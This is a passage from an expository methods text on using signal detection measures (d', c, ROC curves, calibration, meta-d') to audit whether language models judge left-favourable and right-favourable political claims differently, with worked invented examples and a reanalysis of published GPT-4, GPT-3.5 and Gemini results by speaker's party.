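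Researchers commonly use one of two corrections. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the number of accepted claims and 1 to the total number of claims in every cell. The 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0, which become 1/(2N), and rates of 1, which become 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims in the cell. Hubeny and colleagues used the 1/(2N) rule, with 20 headlines per cell.

When a model makes no errors at all, the correction and the number of claims determine d' entirely:

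| Claims per cell | d' with the 1/(2N) rule | d' with the log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.92 | 3.96 |
| 50 | 4.65 | 4.67 |
| 200 | 5.61 | 5.62 |

A model that scores perfectly on 20 true and 20 false claims is good at telling them apart, but the sample is too small to show whether its d' is 4 or 6. Comparing that result with a perfect score on 200 of each would give a sensitivity gap of about 1.7, due only to the difference in sample size.

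Corrections can also exaggerate a gap between cells of equal size. Suppose each cell has 20 claims. The model accepts two false claims on each side, all 20 true left-favourable claims and 19 of the 20 true right-favourable ones, so the sides differ by one answer. The last row of the table shows an alternative correction that Jeff Miller tested, which subtracts 0.0001 from the count instead of 0.5.

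| Correction | d', left-favourable | d', right-favourable | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(2N) | 3.24 | 2.93 | 0.32 |
| Log-linear | 3.16 | 2.64 | 0.52 |
| Subtract 0.0001 | 5.70 | 2.93 | 2.77 |

The sensitivity gap ranges from 0.32 to 2.77, depending on an arbitrary constant. Leaving out cells with extreme rates is no better. Miller found that this also biases the average d'.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two common rules in simulations with true d' values from 0 to 3. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. The bias was worst for very credulous judges. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of .95 and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d' of 0.56. Suero and colleagues still prefer the 1/(2N) rule. They note that it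 leaves most data unchanged, and they cite an objection that Hautus simulated unrealistically extreme thresholds.

For an audit of political claims, the log-linear rule has the advantage of treating all four cells alike. With 200 claims per cell, it changes the threshold gap in the invented audit only from 0.59 to 0.58. The tester should choose a rule before seeing the results, report how many rates were extreme, and repeat the calculation with the other rule. If the gap changes much, the audit needs more claims or harder ones. Hautus also recommends ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, because ratings usually provide some cutoffs at which neither rate is 0 or 1.

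Cells should also contain the same number of items. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which every participant had a d' of 2.56, but half the participants judged 20 items of each kind and the other half judged 80. In 8.8% of the experiments, a standard test found significantly higher sensitivity in the group with fewer items, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%. As a rough guide, he suggests at least 60 trials per cell for a d' between 0 and 2, and 100 to 200 for a d' between 2 and 3. For a d' near 5, it can take up to 1,000 trials before the choice of correction stops mattering.

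### The same audit as a regression

A probit regression can estimate both gaps at once. It predicts the probability that the model accepts a claim from the claim's truth, T, its side, S, and the product of the two:

P(accept) = Φ(β₀ + β₁T + β₂S + β₃TS)

Φ converts a z-score back into a proportion. T is +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one, and S is +½ for a right-favourable claim and −½ for a left-favourable one. The expression in brackets is therefore z(H) for true claims and z(FA) for false ones. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) gives d' = β₁ + β₃S, and averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = −(β₀ + β₂S). Substituting the two values of S then gives the coefficients.

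| Coefficient | What it equals | Value in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| β₀, intercept | Minus the average c of the two sides | −0.07 |
| β₁, truth | The average d' of the two sides | 2.10 |
| β₂, side | Minus the threshold gap (c for the right minus c for the left) | −0.59 |
| β₃, truth × side | d' for the right minus d' for the left | −0.04 |

The minus sign on β₂ is needed because a negative coefficient for side means that the model accepts right-favourable claims less readily, so its threshold for them is higher. With one answer per claim and no other predictors, the regression gives the same estimates and standard errors as the hand calculation.

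This mapping depends on how the categories are coded, and many programs use 0 and 1 by default. If false and left-favourable claims are coded 0, the coefficient for side compares only the false claims on the two sides, so it equals the difference in z(FA) rather than the negative of the threshold gap. In this audit it would be −0.56, close enough to the correct −0.59 that the mistake would be easy to miss. For the ill-informed model in the first section, whose c was zero on both sides, it would be 0.50. A tester would then report that the model was too ready to accept right-favourable claims, although its only fault was poor discrimination.

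Zloteanu and Vuorre use this kind of regression to analyse people's judgments of lies. They code truth as ±0.5, but a "lie" is the signal in their study, so a positive c means reluctance to say "lie", which is the opposite of scepticism about claims. They code experimental groups as 0 and 1 and use further commands to recover each group's d' and c. Anyone adapting their code to an audit has to change both the signal and the group coding.

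A regression can also adjust for other differences between the claims, such as their age or how familiar they seem to human raters. The tester needs to include each predictor both on its own, to capture its effect on c, and multiplied by truth, to capture its effect on d'. Sultan and colleagues did this for analytical thinking, congruence and other factors in their meta-analysis. Dong and colleagues, who studied when models act, replaced the yes-or-no truth label with an evidence score for each question. The slope of the model's "yes" rate against that score then corresponds to d', and the score at which the model goes from answering mostly "no" to mostly "yes" corresponds to c.

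### Repeated answers to one claim

Models can answer the same question differently when asked again, so a tester may ask about each claim ten times. The invented audit would then have 8,000 answers. Entering them all in the formula as independent observations would shrink the intervals to ±0.14 for the sensitivity gap and ±0.07 for the threshold gap. These intervals would be far too narrow, because there are still only 800 claims and ten answers about one unusually hard claim are not evidence about other claims.

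*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this mistake "sacrificial pseudoreplication" and gives a formula for its size. If each claim has m answers and the correlation between answers to the same claim is ρ, the variance is 1 + ρ(m − 1) times what it would be for independent answers. This factor is called the design effect. For ten answers with a correlation of .9, it is 9.1, so the 2,000 answers in a cell give only about as much information as 220 independent ones. The tester would have made ten times as many requests to gain the equivalent of 20 extra claims per cell. Repetition would help more if answers to the same claim varied more.

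Evan Miller's solution is to average the answers to each question before computing the standard error. In an audit, the tester would find the share of "true" answers for each claim and average these shares within each cell to get H or FA. The variance of the shares, divided by the number of claims, then replaces p(1 − p)/n in the formula for var(z).

The same problem arises if several claims come from one speech or concern one event. Suppose the 200 claims in each cell form 40 groups of five, and answers within a group have a correlation of .3. The design effect is then 2.2, which widens the intervals to ±0.65 for the sensitivity gap and ±0.33 for the threshold gap. The threshold gap of 0.59 would still be clearly above zero.

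A regression can use random effects to account for repeated answers. It adds a term for each claim that raises or lowers the language model's chance of accepting that claim every time, and assumes these terms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. Sultan and colleagues included such a term for every headline. The terms are useful only when each claim has several answers, from repeated questions, different prompts or different models, because with one answer per claim the regression can't distinguish them from ordinary variation in the answers. According to the 2026 paper *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, random effects for groups of questions account for the same correlation as Miller's clustered standard errors if all the questions in a group are equally correlated, and a disagreement between the two methods is a useful sign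 that the correlations are unequal.

Random effects also change the scale of d' and c. The coefficients describe a single claim, with only the variation between repeated answers as noise. To recover rates across all the claims, the tester has to divide the coefficients by √(1 + σ²). If σ is 1, the audit's d' of 2.10 would appear in the regression as 2.97, and its threshold gap of 0.59 as 0.83. A model that nearly always repeats its answer has a very large σ, so its coefficients can become enormous even if the share of claims it accepts stays the same.

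Zloteanu and Vuorre regard the smaller values from pooled data as underestimates. In an audit of one model, though, the two curves include the differences between claims, so the rescaled values are the right comparison for a d' from simple counts.

Even with more models in the regression, a tester still needs more claims, because all the models judge the same sample of claims. The tester also needs enough models to draw a conclusion about language models in general. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should produce false positives 5% of the time can produce them 8% to 12% of the time.

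### An index called "ideological bias"

In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) introduce b', an index of "ideological bias expression" in people's judgments. They asked two samples of Germans, 446 and 1,359 people, whether statements about climate and energy or about migration and security were true. They computed an ordinary d' for each person. Despite its name, b' is not a threshold but a comparison of how accurately the person judged two sets of statements.

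The sets depend on which side the correct answer favours, not which side the claim favours. One statement was "Greenhouse gas emissions in Germany are still increasing every year." Believing it would help the left's case for climate action, so in the terms used here it is left-favourable. But it is false, and the correct answer suits the right, so Stolp and colleagues put it in the set called Task-Right. That set contains true right-favourable claims and false left-favourable ones, and Task-Left contains the other two kinds. The index is:

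b' = z(share correct in Task-Right) − z(share correct in Task-Left)

A negative b' indicates a left-leaning bias. In the invented audit, the model accepted 150 true right-favourable claims and rejected 160 false left-favourable ones, so it got 310 of 400 correct in Task-Right (.775). In Task-Left it got 180 + 184 = 364 correct (.91). Its b' is therefore −0.59, the same size as the threshold gap but with the opposite sign. A model that readily accepts left-favourable claims and rejects right-favourable ones does well in Task-Left and badly in Task-Right, so b' often follows the threshold gap rather than the sensitivity gap. The ill-informed model in the first section has a b' of zero despite a sensitivity gap of 1.00.

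Even so, the two measures can disagree. Suppose a model has a c of 0.8 on both sides, but a d' of 3 for left-favourable claims and 1 for right-favourable ones. It has no threshold gap, yet it gets 83% right in Task-Left and 69% in Task-Right, so b' is −0.47. The difference arises because the same threshold makes the model reject many more true claims on the side where its d' is lower. Stolp and colleagues state that b' is not a criterion like c, and reading it as one here would wrongly suggest that the model has a left-leaning threshold.

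Their 20 statements are also not a neutral sample of claims. They dropped 12 of their 30 candidates because political orientation or political knowledge did not predict correct answers as expected. This makes sense for a scale that measures differences between people, but it leaves statements on which German partisans tend to disagree, with only about five in each of the four cells.

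## Using confidence: ROC curves and calibration

True-or-false verdicts give only one point on each side's ROC curve, and many curves pass through that point. The formula for d' selects one of them by assuming that true and false claims vary equally in how true they look to the model. If they don't, a difference in threshold can look like a difference in discrimination. Graded answers give more points on each curve, so the tester can check the assumption.

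### A false sensitivity gap

Suppose a model knows some true claims very well and others hardly at all, so the true claims vary more than the false ones. The false claims have a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the true claims have a centre of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.67. These curves are the same for both political sides. With the threshold at t, z(FA) is −t, as before, but z(H) is now (2.5 − t)/1.67. Replacing −t with z(FA) gives a straight line:

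z(H) = 1.5 + 0.6 · z(FA)

If the standard deviations were equal, the slope would be 1 and z(H) − z(FA) would be the same at every threshold. With a slope of 0.6, this difference changes with the threshold. The table shows what happens if the model has a higher threshold for right-favourable claims.

| Claims | FA | H | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favourable | .20 | .84 | 1.84 | −0.08 |
| Right-favourable | .05 | .70 | 2.16 | 0.57 |

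The threshold gap is real, but the sensitivity gap of 0.32 is spurious. A tester would wrongly conclude that the model discriminates better among right-favourable claims, and a larger test would seem to confirm it. With 1,000 claims per cell, the 95% interval for the sensitivity gap would be about 0.32 ± 0.20, which excludes zero. If the slope were above 1, the side with the higher threshold would instead seem to have the lower d'.

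Unequal variance can also hide a real difference in discrimination. In Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment, d' was 0.58 for congenial headlines and 0.55 for uncongenial ones, but the thresholds were far apart. If the slope had been 0.8, which is typical of human recognition memory, the same averages would imply discrimination of about 0.63 for congenial headlines and 0.42 for uncongenial ones, on the measure explained below. We can't determine the slope from those averages. The finding that politics affects c but not d' therefore depends partly on assuming equal variance.

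### From ratings to a curve

Suppose the same model rates each claim on a four-step scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The tester can set the cutoff between acceptance and rejection at any of three points.

| Answers counted as acceptance | FA | H | z(FA) | z(H) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely true" | .05 | .70 | −1.64 | 0.51 | 2.16 |
| Also "probably true" | .20 | .84 | −0.84 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
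| Also "probably false" | .50 | .93 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

One set of answers gives three different values of d', a clear sign that the variances are unequal. When z(H) is plotted against z(FA), the three points lie on a straight line with an intercept of 1.5 and a slope, s, of 0.6. The slope is the standard deviation of the false claims divided by that of the true claims, so it would be 1 if the variances were equal. Two cutoffs are enough to fix a line, and a third helps to check whether the points lie on one.

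The measure d_a uses the whole line:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × intercept

d_a is the distance between the centres of the two curves, divided by a kind of average of their standard deviations (the square root of the mean variance). In the example it is 1.82 at every threshold. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. For a single point on a line of known slope, the intercept is z(H) − s · z(FA). The formula in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* multiplies z(H) by s instead, which would make the result depend on the threshold.

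AUC is the share of true–false pairs in which the true claim has the higher score, with ties counting as half. It doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, but if the scores for true claims and for false claims both are, AUC equals Φ(d_a/√2), which is .90 here. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if the model rates every claim on one political side lower by the same amount, that side's AUC stays the same.

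The tester should compute AUC separately for each side, because pooling the claims mixes discrimination with lean. Suppose d' is 2 on both sides, but the model scores right-favourable claims one standard deviation lower than left-favourable claims of the same truth value. AUC is .92 within each side but falls to .90 if the tester pools the claims, because the model ranks some false left-favourable claims above true right-favourable ones.

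Coarse scales lower AUC. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an area of .88 instead of .90, and a single verdict gives .82. If a model uses many steps of the scale for left-favourable claims but only two for right-favourable ones, part of any difference in AUC may come from the number of steps. Fitting a line and computing d_a reduces this problem if there are enough distinct cutoffs.

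### Unequal variance in language models

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, from March 2026, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli fitted curves of this kind to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. He scored each answer by its average log probability per token and measured how well the scores separated each model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

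The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. The slope of 0.6 in the invented example falls within this range. A slope below 1 means that scores varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. Cacioli suggests that a model has learned some correct answers thoroughly and others barely, while its wrong answers are guesses with middling probabilities.

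He also tested whether temperature only shifts the threshold, in which case raising it would change c but not AUC. Between the lowest temperature (0.1) and the highest (2.0), AUC rose by .07 to .15 and c rose too, while accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%. The rise in AUC reflects a wider gap between the scores for right and wrong answers, not greater knowledge. Temperature also changes which answer the model writes, so the test compares different answers at each setting.

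An audit of fixed claims can avoid that complication. If the score is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false" for the next token, temperature divides every score by the same number, which leaves AUC unchanged. If the tester instead samples written verdicts, a high temperature adds noise, which pulls both d' and c towards zero.

The comparison between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama is the most relevant to response bias. Their d_a values differed by only 0.055 (1.45 for the base model and 1.39 for the tuned one), while c differed by 0.48 (−1.92 and −2.40). Instruction tuning seemed to make the model more willing to give high confidence without much affecting how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, though this is only one pair of models. An attempt to move the criterion by prompting models to be cautious hardly changed c, but it lowered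 d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and made the instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions.

The scores measured fluency as well as correctness. When Cacioli had the models score the official correct answers, they usually gave them lower probabilities than their own wrong answers, and d_a was about zero. When the comparison was with randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a was 1.7 to 3.4. A model gives high probability to wording it would naturally use, whether or not the content is right. In a political audit, a score based on the probability of a whole claim could therefore favour whichever side's phrasing is more common in the training text. The probability of the single word "true" after the claim is less affected by this problem.

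A later paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), changed some of the results by reanalysing the same answers and adding a fourth model. It found that the automatic grader was biased by length. The grader often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With corrected grades and a different grouping of the scores, the slopes on trivia questions at a temperature of 1 ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, and the base model's slope was above 1.

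Most of the change in those slopes seems to come from the grouping. He had already obtained slopes of 0.86, 0.81 and 1.18 for the three original models before correcting the grades, by sorting the scores into eight groups of equal size instead of 20 of equal width. The temperature result is also less certain now. In three of the four models, the confidence scores were about as informative about correctness at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1. The difference in d_a between the two versions of Llama grew to 0.12. He did not recalculate c, so its shift of 0.48 is still based on the old grades.

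All these trials concern a model's answers to trivia, so they do not establish what slope to expect for political claims, but they show that a tester cannot assume a slope of 1 or 0.6. The tester should estimate the slope separately for each side, then check that the sensitivity gap remains when the scores are grouped differently.

### Signed calibration by side

AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their values. A model that gave every true claim a 52% probability of being true and every false one 51% would have a perfect AUC of 1. Calibration does depend on the values. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability are true.

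The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, for example, sort probabilities into ten equal bands, take the absolute difference between the average probability and the observed frequency in each band, and average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band. For claims:

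ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share true in band b − average stated probability in band b|

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability of being true to each of 100 left-favourable claims and 100 right-favourable claims. If 80 of the left-favourable claims and 60 of the right-favourable claims are true, the model rates the left-favourable claims 10 points too low and the right-favourable claims 10 points too high, but ECE is 10 points for both groups. When the groups are pooled, ECE is zero, because 140 of the 200 claims, or 70%, are true.

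The tester should therefore keep the sign of the error and draw a calibration curve for each side. In the next invented example, the error is the stated probability minus the share of claims that are true, so a positive error means the model gives the claims too high a probability.

| Stated probability | Left-favourable, share true | Error | Right-favourable, share true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
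| 20% | 14% | +6 | 28% | −8 |
| 50% | 41% | +9 | 60% | −10 |
| 80% | 74% | +6 | 87% | −7 |

This model overrates left-favourable claims and underrates right-favourable ones at every level. With equal numbers of claims from each side, the pooled curve would be off by at most one point.

A single signed average of the calibration errors for each side can hide overconfidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 35% of the claims a model rates 20% likely to be true are true, and 65% of those it rates 80% likely are true, the errors are −15 and +15 percentage points. With equal numbers of claims in the two groups, the average error is zero, even though the model's probabilities are too extreme in both directions.

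ECE also rises by chance in small samples, because absolute errors cannot cancel. In a band of 20 claims rated 70%, a perfectly calibrated model would miss by about 8 points on average, compared with less than 3 points in a band of 200. The side with fewer claims will therefore tend to look worse calibrated. Signed errors vary just as much by chance, but chance does not bias them in either direction.

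The mix of true and false claims has an even larger effect on calibration, but does not affect AUC. Among the viral statements that Garrett and Bond collected, 78 of the 106 left-favourable ones were true, compared with 12 of the 67 right-favourable ones. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on both sides for claims like these, and a tester then gives it equal numbers of true and false claims on each side, drawn at random from the same population. Of the claims it rates as 70% likely to be true, only 46% of the left-favourable ones would be true, but 91% of the right-favourable ones would be.

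A model that had only learned how often each side's viral claims were true would appear to lean heavily to the left. To avoid this, the tester can weight the true and false claims to match the population of interest before drawing the curves. The report should state which mix the tester used.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. Cacioli compares two models. One is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The other is right 80% of the time, with 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though its ECE is 16 points.

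Correcting a model's probabilities afterwards can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found that standard corrections often cut ECE from above .40 to below .03, partly by moving every probability closer to the overall rate of correct answers. Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot change AUC. A tester should therefore report both AUC and signed calibration.

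Probabilities may also help show whether a high c for right-favourable claims comes from a stricter standard or from lower plausibility, which verdicts alone can't show. The tester can ask for a verdict in one conversation and a probability in another. If the verdict switches from "false" to "true" at about 50% for left-favourable claims and 70% for right-favourable ones, the model seems to apply different standards. If it switches at the same probability for both, but right-favourable claims get lower probabilities than their truth warrants, the high c comes from lower plausibility. This test works only if the stated probability measures how true the claim looks to the model, not how ready the model is to accept it.

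### What stated confidence measures

According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can, to some extent, distinguish the questions they answer correctly from those they do not. Most later studies measure this ability with an AUC that compares correct with incorrect answers. This AUC is not interchangeable with the AUC for true and false claims.

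Results for stated confidence range from near chance to fairly good. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports AUCs from .74 to .88 for six models tested on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports AUCs of only .51 to .68 for numerical confidence in four models that answered without extended reasoning. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing their results does not show how much the method of asking matters.

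Stated confidence is also usually too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, though the questions were very hard for at least some of the models. Gemma-3-4B answered only 16% correctly. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2's most common confidence rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the overconfidence of two small models to a few internal components, mostly in the middle and later layers.

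Models also use few of the available numbers. In Dai and Wang's study, the three most common values on a scale from 0 to 100 made up 78% to 92% of answers, depending on the model. This leaves few points for an ROC curve. If a model gives the same number to two thirds of the claims, no cutoff can separate the true claims in that group from the false ones. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which improved their measure of confidence quality in every model, though that measure has a problem described below.

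Kumaran's experiments bear on whether a stated probability reflects plausibility or readiness to accept. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with AUC higher by up to .26. Token probabilities usually predicted the choice and the answer's correctness about equally well.

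The part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain still predicted the choice but was almost unrelated to correctness. The general pattern also held in four reasoning models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that a model forms its stated confidence in a separate evaluation after the answer, rather than simply deriving it from the token probabilities.

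If this carries over to political claims, stated confidence could differ between the sides because the model endorses one side's claims more readily. The stated probability would then already include some of the response bias, making it hard to find a difference between the sides in the probability at which verdicts switch. A tester with access to token probabilities should compare them with the stated ones.

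Token probabilities are not always better, but in Kumaran's study they had AUCs of .62 to .80, above both kinds of stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar difference in a 4-billion-parameter model that stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of questions. Its stated confidence had an AUC of .55, while a measure of how evenly it spread probability over possible first tokens had an AUC of .70.

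But "token probability" covers several measures. Wang and colleagues had four open models score texts for qualities such as politeness. Calibration error was .18 to .23 when they averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the model's score, and .43 to .54 when they used the model's stated confidence. When they asked the model whether its score was correct and used the probability of "True", the error was .36 to .69. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked a similar true-or-false question about answers to general knowledge questions, and this measure was better calibrated than stated percentages in all six instruction-tuned models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) concludes that which signal looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

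A model's stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own message or in the user's. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's message, depending on how they asked. A tester should therefore ask "How likely is it that this claim is true?" and not "How confident are you in your verdict?" Answers to the first question also show which way the model errs. If a model wrongly rejects many right-favourable claims with 95% confidence, a plot of its confidence in its verdicts shows only that it is overconfident. Converting those answers to a 5% probability that each claim is true shows that the model underrates right-favourable claims.

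Dropping the claims on which the model is unsure can move an estimate further from the one that human labels give. Wang and colleagues show this in an analysis of how inflation relates to the tone of statements by the US central bank. Human labels gave a coefficient of .086, and GPT-5-nano's labels gave .048. Keeping only the model's labels with stated confidence above 90 lowered the coefficient further, to .026. In an audit, a similar filter could remove different kinds of claims from each side.

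### Insight into errors

A tester may also want to know how well the model's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, which is called metacognitive sensitivity, and whether it does so equally well on both sides. Comparing the two sides' AUCs for this separation is not a fair test, because the information available depends on d'. A judge with a neutral threshold who uses all the evidence perfectly would reach an AUC of about .66 with a d' of 1 and .80 with a d' of 2, so a model with those two scores on the two sides could be using its evidence perfectly on both.

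A gap in AUC between left-favourable and right-favourable claims could mean that the model's confidence is less informative for one side, or only that those claims are harder. Grimbly faced the same problem when comparing languages. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of .82 in English and .60 in 16 African languages. When he kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap almost vanished. When he instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but accuracy was still lower in the African languages. He could not tell from these data which explanation was right.

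Meta-d' corrects for differences in d'. It is the d' that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings (Servajean and Servajean, 2026, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*). Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the verdicts, and a lower value means that some is lost. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-way tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1.

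Cacioli warns that meta-d' requires a choice between two answers, which open questions do not provide. If researchers instead treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories, d' and meta-d' come from the same table of confidence ratings, and their ratio is a poor measure of insight. Dai and Wang calculated M-ratios in roughly this way, which weakens their case for the 0–20 scale. True-or-false verdicts on political claims are a choice between two answers, so a tester could compute an M-ratio for each side.

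Two studies have done this with people. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023), 500 Americans judged 140 headlines and rated their confidence in each judgment. Republicans were less accurate, but both parties had good insight into their errors, and Republicans had slightly higher M-ratios on a politically balanced subset of 64 headlines.

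Geers, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation*, analysed 1,191 people's answers to a 12-wave survey. Garrett and Bond's study, whose main results they also set out to re-establish, also had 12 waves. The average M-ratio was close to 1, with no credible overall difference between the parties. However, PsyPost's *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency study finds* reports that Republicans and conservatives had less insight into their judgments of statements that contradicted their beliefs. Geers and colleagues define such statements as true ones that favour the other side and false ones that favour one's own.

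That difference may be partly due to the choice of statements. By Garrett and Bond's counts, 133 statements fit the definition for Republicans and only 40 for Democrats, and no statement is in both groups. The two parties' M-ratios are therefore based on different statements, and a language model's M-ratios for left-favourable and right-favourable claims would be too.

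## What studies of language models show so far

No published study appears to report both discrimination (d' or AUC) and response bias (c) for a language model's judgments of left-favourable and right-favourable claims. Researchers have computed both for other tasks, including trivia in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* and tool use in Dong and colleagues' experiments. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does so for refusals, counting a refused harmful request as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm. In Laubrock's authorship task, changing the prompt likewise affected response bias more than discrimination. It reliably shifted c in all 14 comparisons where the models' verdicts still varied enough to be informative, but shifted d' in only three of them.

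None of these studies sorted its material by party. Other studies did, but they measured something else, such as accuracy, refusals of false premises or the slant of errors. One of them still contains enough figures to calculate d' and c by the speaker's party.

### Statements by Democrats and Republicans

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how models exaggerate the positions of the two American parties in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. In an appendix, they tested four models on 3,547 statements by Democrats and Republicans. They took the statements from a 2017 collection of PolitiFact verdicts, keeping only those labelled "true" or "false". The models had to answer 1 for true or 0 for false.

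The appendix reports accuracy and "false positives" for each party. The false-positive figures fit the others only if they are the percentage of all statements that were false but that the model called true. GPT-4 judged 910 of the Democrats' 1,440 statements correctly (63.2%) and called 91 false statements true (6.3%). Since 633 of the statements were false, it called 14% of the false ones true and rejected the other 542. The other 368 correct answers must come from the 807 true statements, so H is .46. The Republican row is calculated the same way.

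| Speaker's party | True | False | Accuracy | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 807 | 633 | .632 | .46 | .14 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Republican | 808 | 1,299 | .707 | .38 | .09 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 leaned towards judging statements from both parties false, and leaned further that way for Republicans' statements. The gap in threshold was 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.32. Sensitivity was 0.08 higher for Republicans' statements, but the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.27, so the difference could easily be zero.

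GPT-4 was 7.5 percentage points more accurate on Republicans' statements than on Democrats', but this gap is misleading because GPT-4 tended to judge statements false, and 62% of the Republicans' statements were false, compared with 44% of the Democrats'. With equal numbers of true and false statements from each party, its accuracy would have been about 66% for Democrats and 65% for Republicans.

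Jeoung and colleagues also repeated the test with the speaker's party or name in the prompt. The next table shows the same calculation for three of the models.

| Model and prompt | d', Democrats | d', Republicans | c, Democrats | c, Republicans | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, statement alone | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, party given | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
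| GPT-4, speaker given | 0.94 | 1.11 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, statement alone | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Gemini Pro, statement alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Adding the speaker's name lowered GPT-4's threshold by about 0.65 for both parties, so the gap between them didn't change. Naming the party had a similar but smaller effect. The gap therefore doesn't depend on an explicit party label, although GPT-4 may have been able to infer the party from the statement. The Gemini figures are rougher, because the model left about 6% of the statements unanswered and the calculation assumes these were like the rest.

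All three models had a higher threshold for Republicans' statements, and none was clearly worse at telling their true statements from their false ones. For these models and statements, that favours the threshold explanation over the knowledge explanation. But the comparison sorts statements by who made them, not by which side they favour, and politicians sometimes say things that help their opponents. Nobody matched the two parties' statements for difficulty or plausibility, either. If Republicans' true statements sounded less plausible and their false ones were more obviously false, the measured threshold, c, would rise in the same way.

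The threshold gap could also reflect the parties' different mixes of true and false statements. A judge who knows the mix makes the fewest errors by setting c at ln(false/true)/d', where "false" and "true" are the numbers of false and true statements. With a d' of 1, that is −0.24 for the Democrats' statements and 0.47 for the Republicans', a gap of 0.72, which is more than three times GPT-4's. The models received no information about the mix, but they could have learned it from fact-checks in their training data. They could also have learned the verdicts themselves, since the collection had been public for years.

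The results for the fourth model, Llama 2, show how abstention can distort such a comparison. When the prompt gave the party, its accuracy was 74% on Democrats' statements and 57% on Republicans', a gap that Jeoung and colleagues point to. But Llama 2 answered only 1.6% of the Democrats' statements and 5.3% of the Republicans', so the 74% represents just 17 correct answers out of 23.

All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Any laboratory could repeat the test on a newer model in an afternoon, preferably with more recent claims.

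### False premises about German parties

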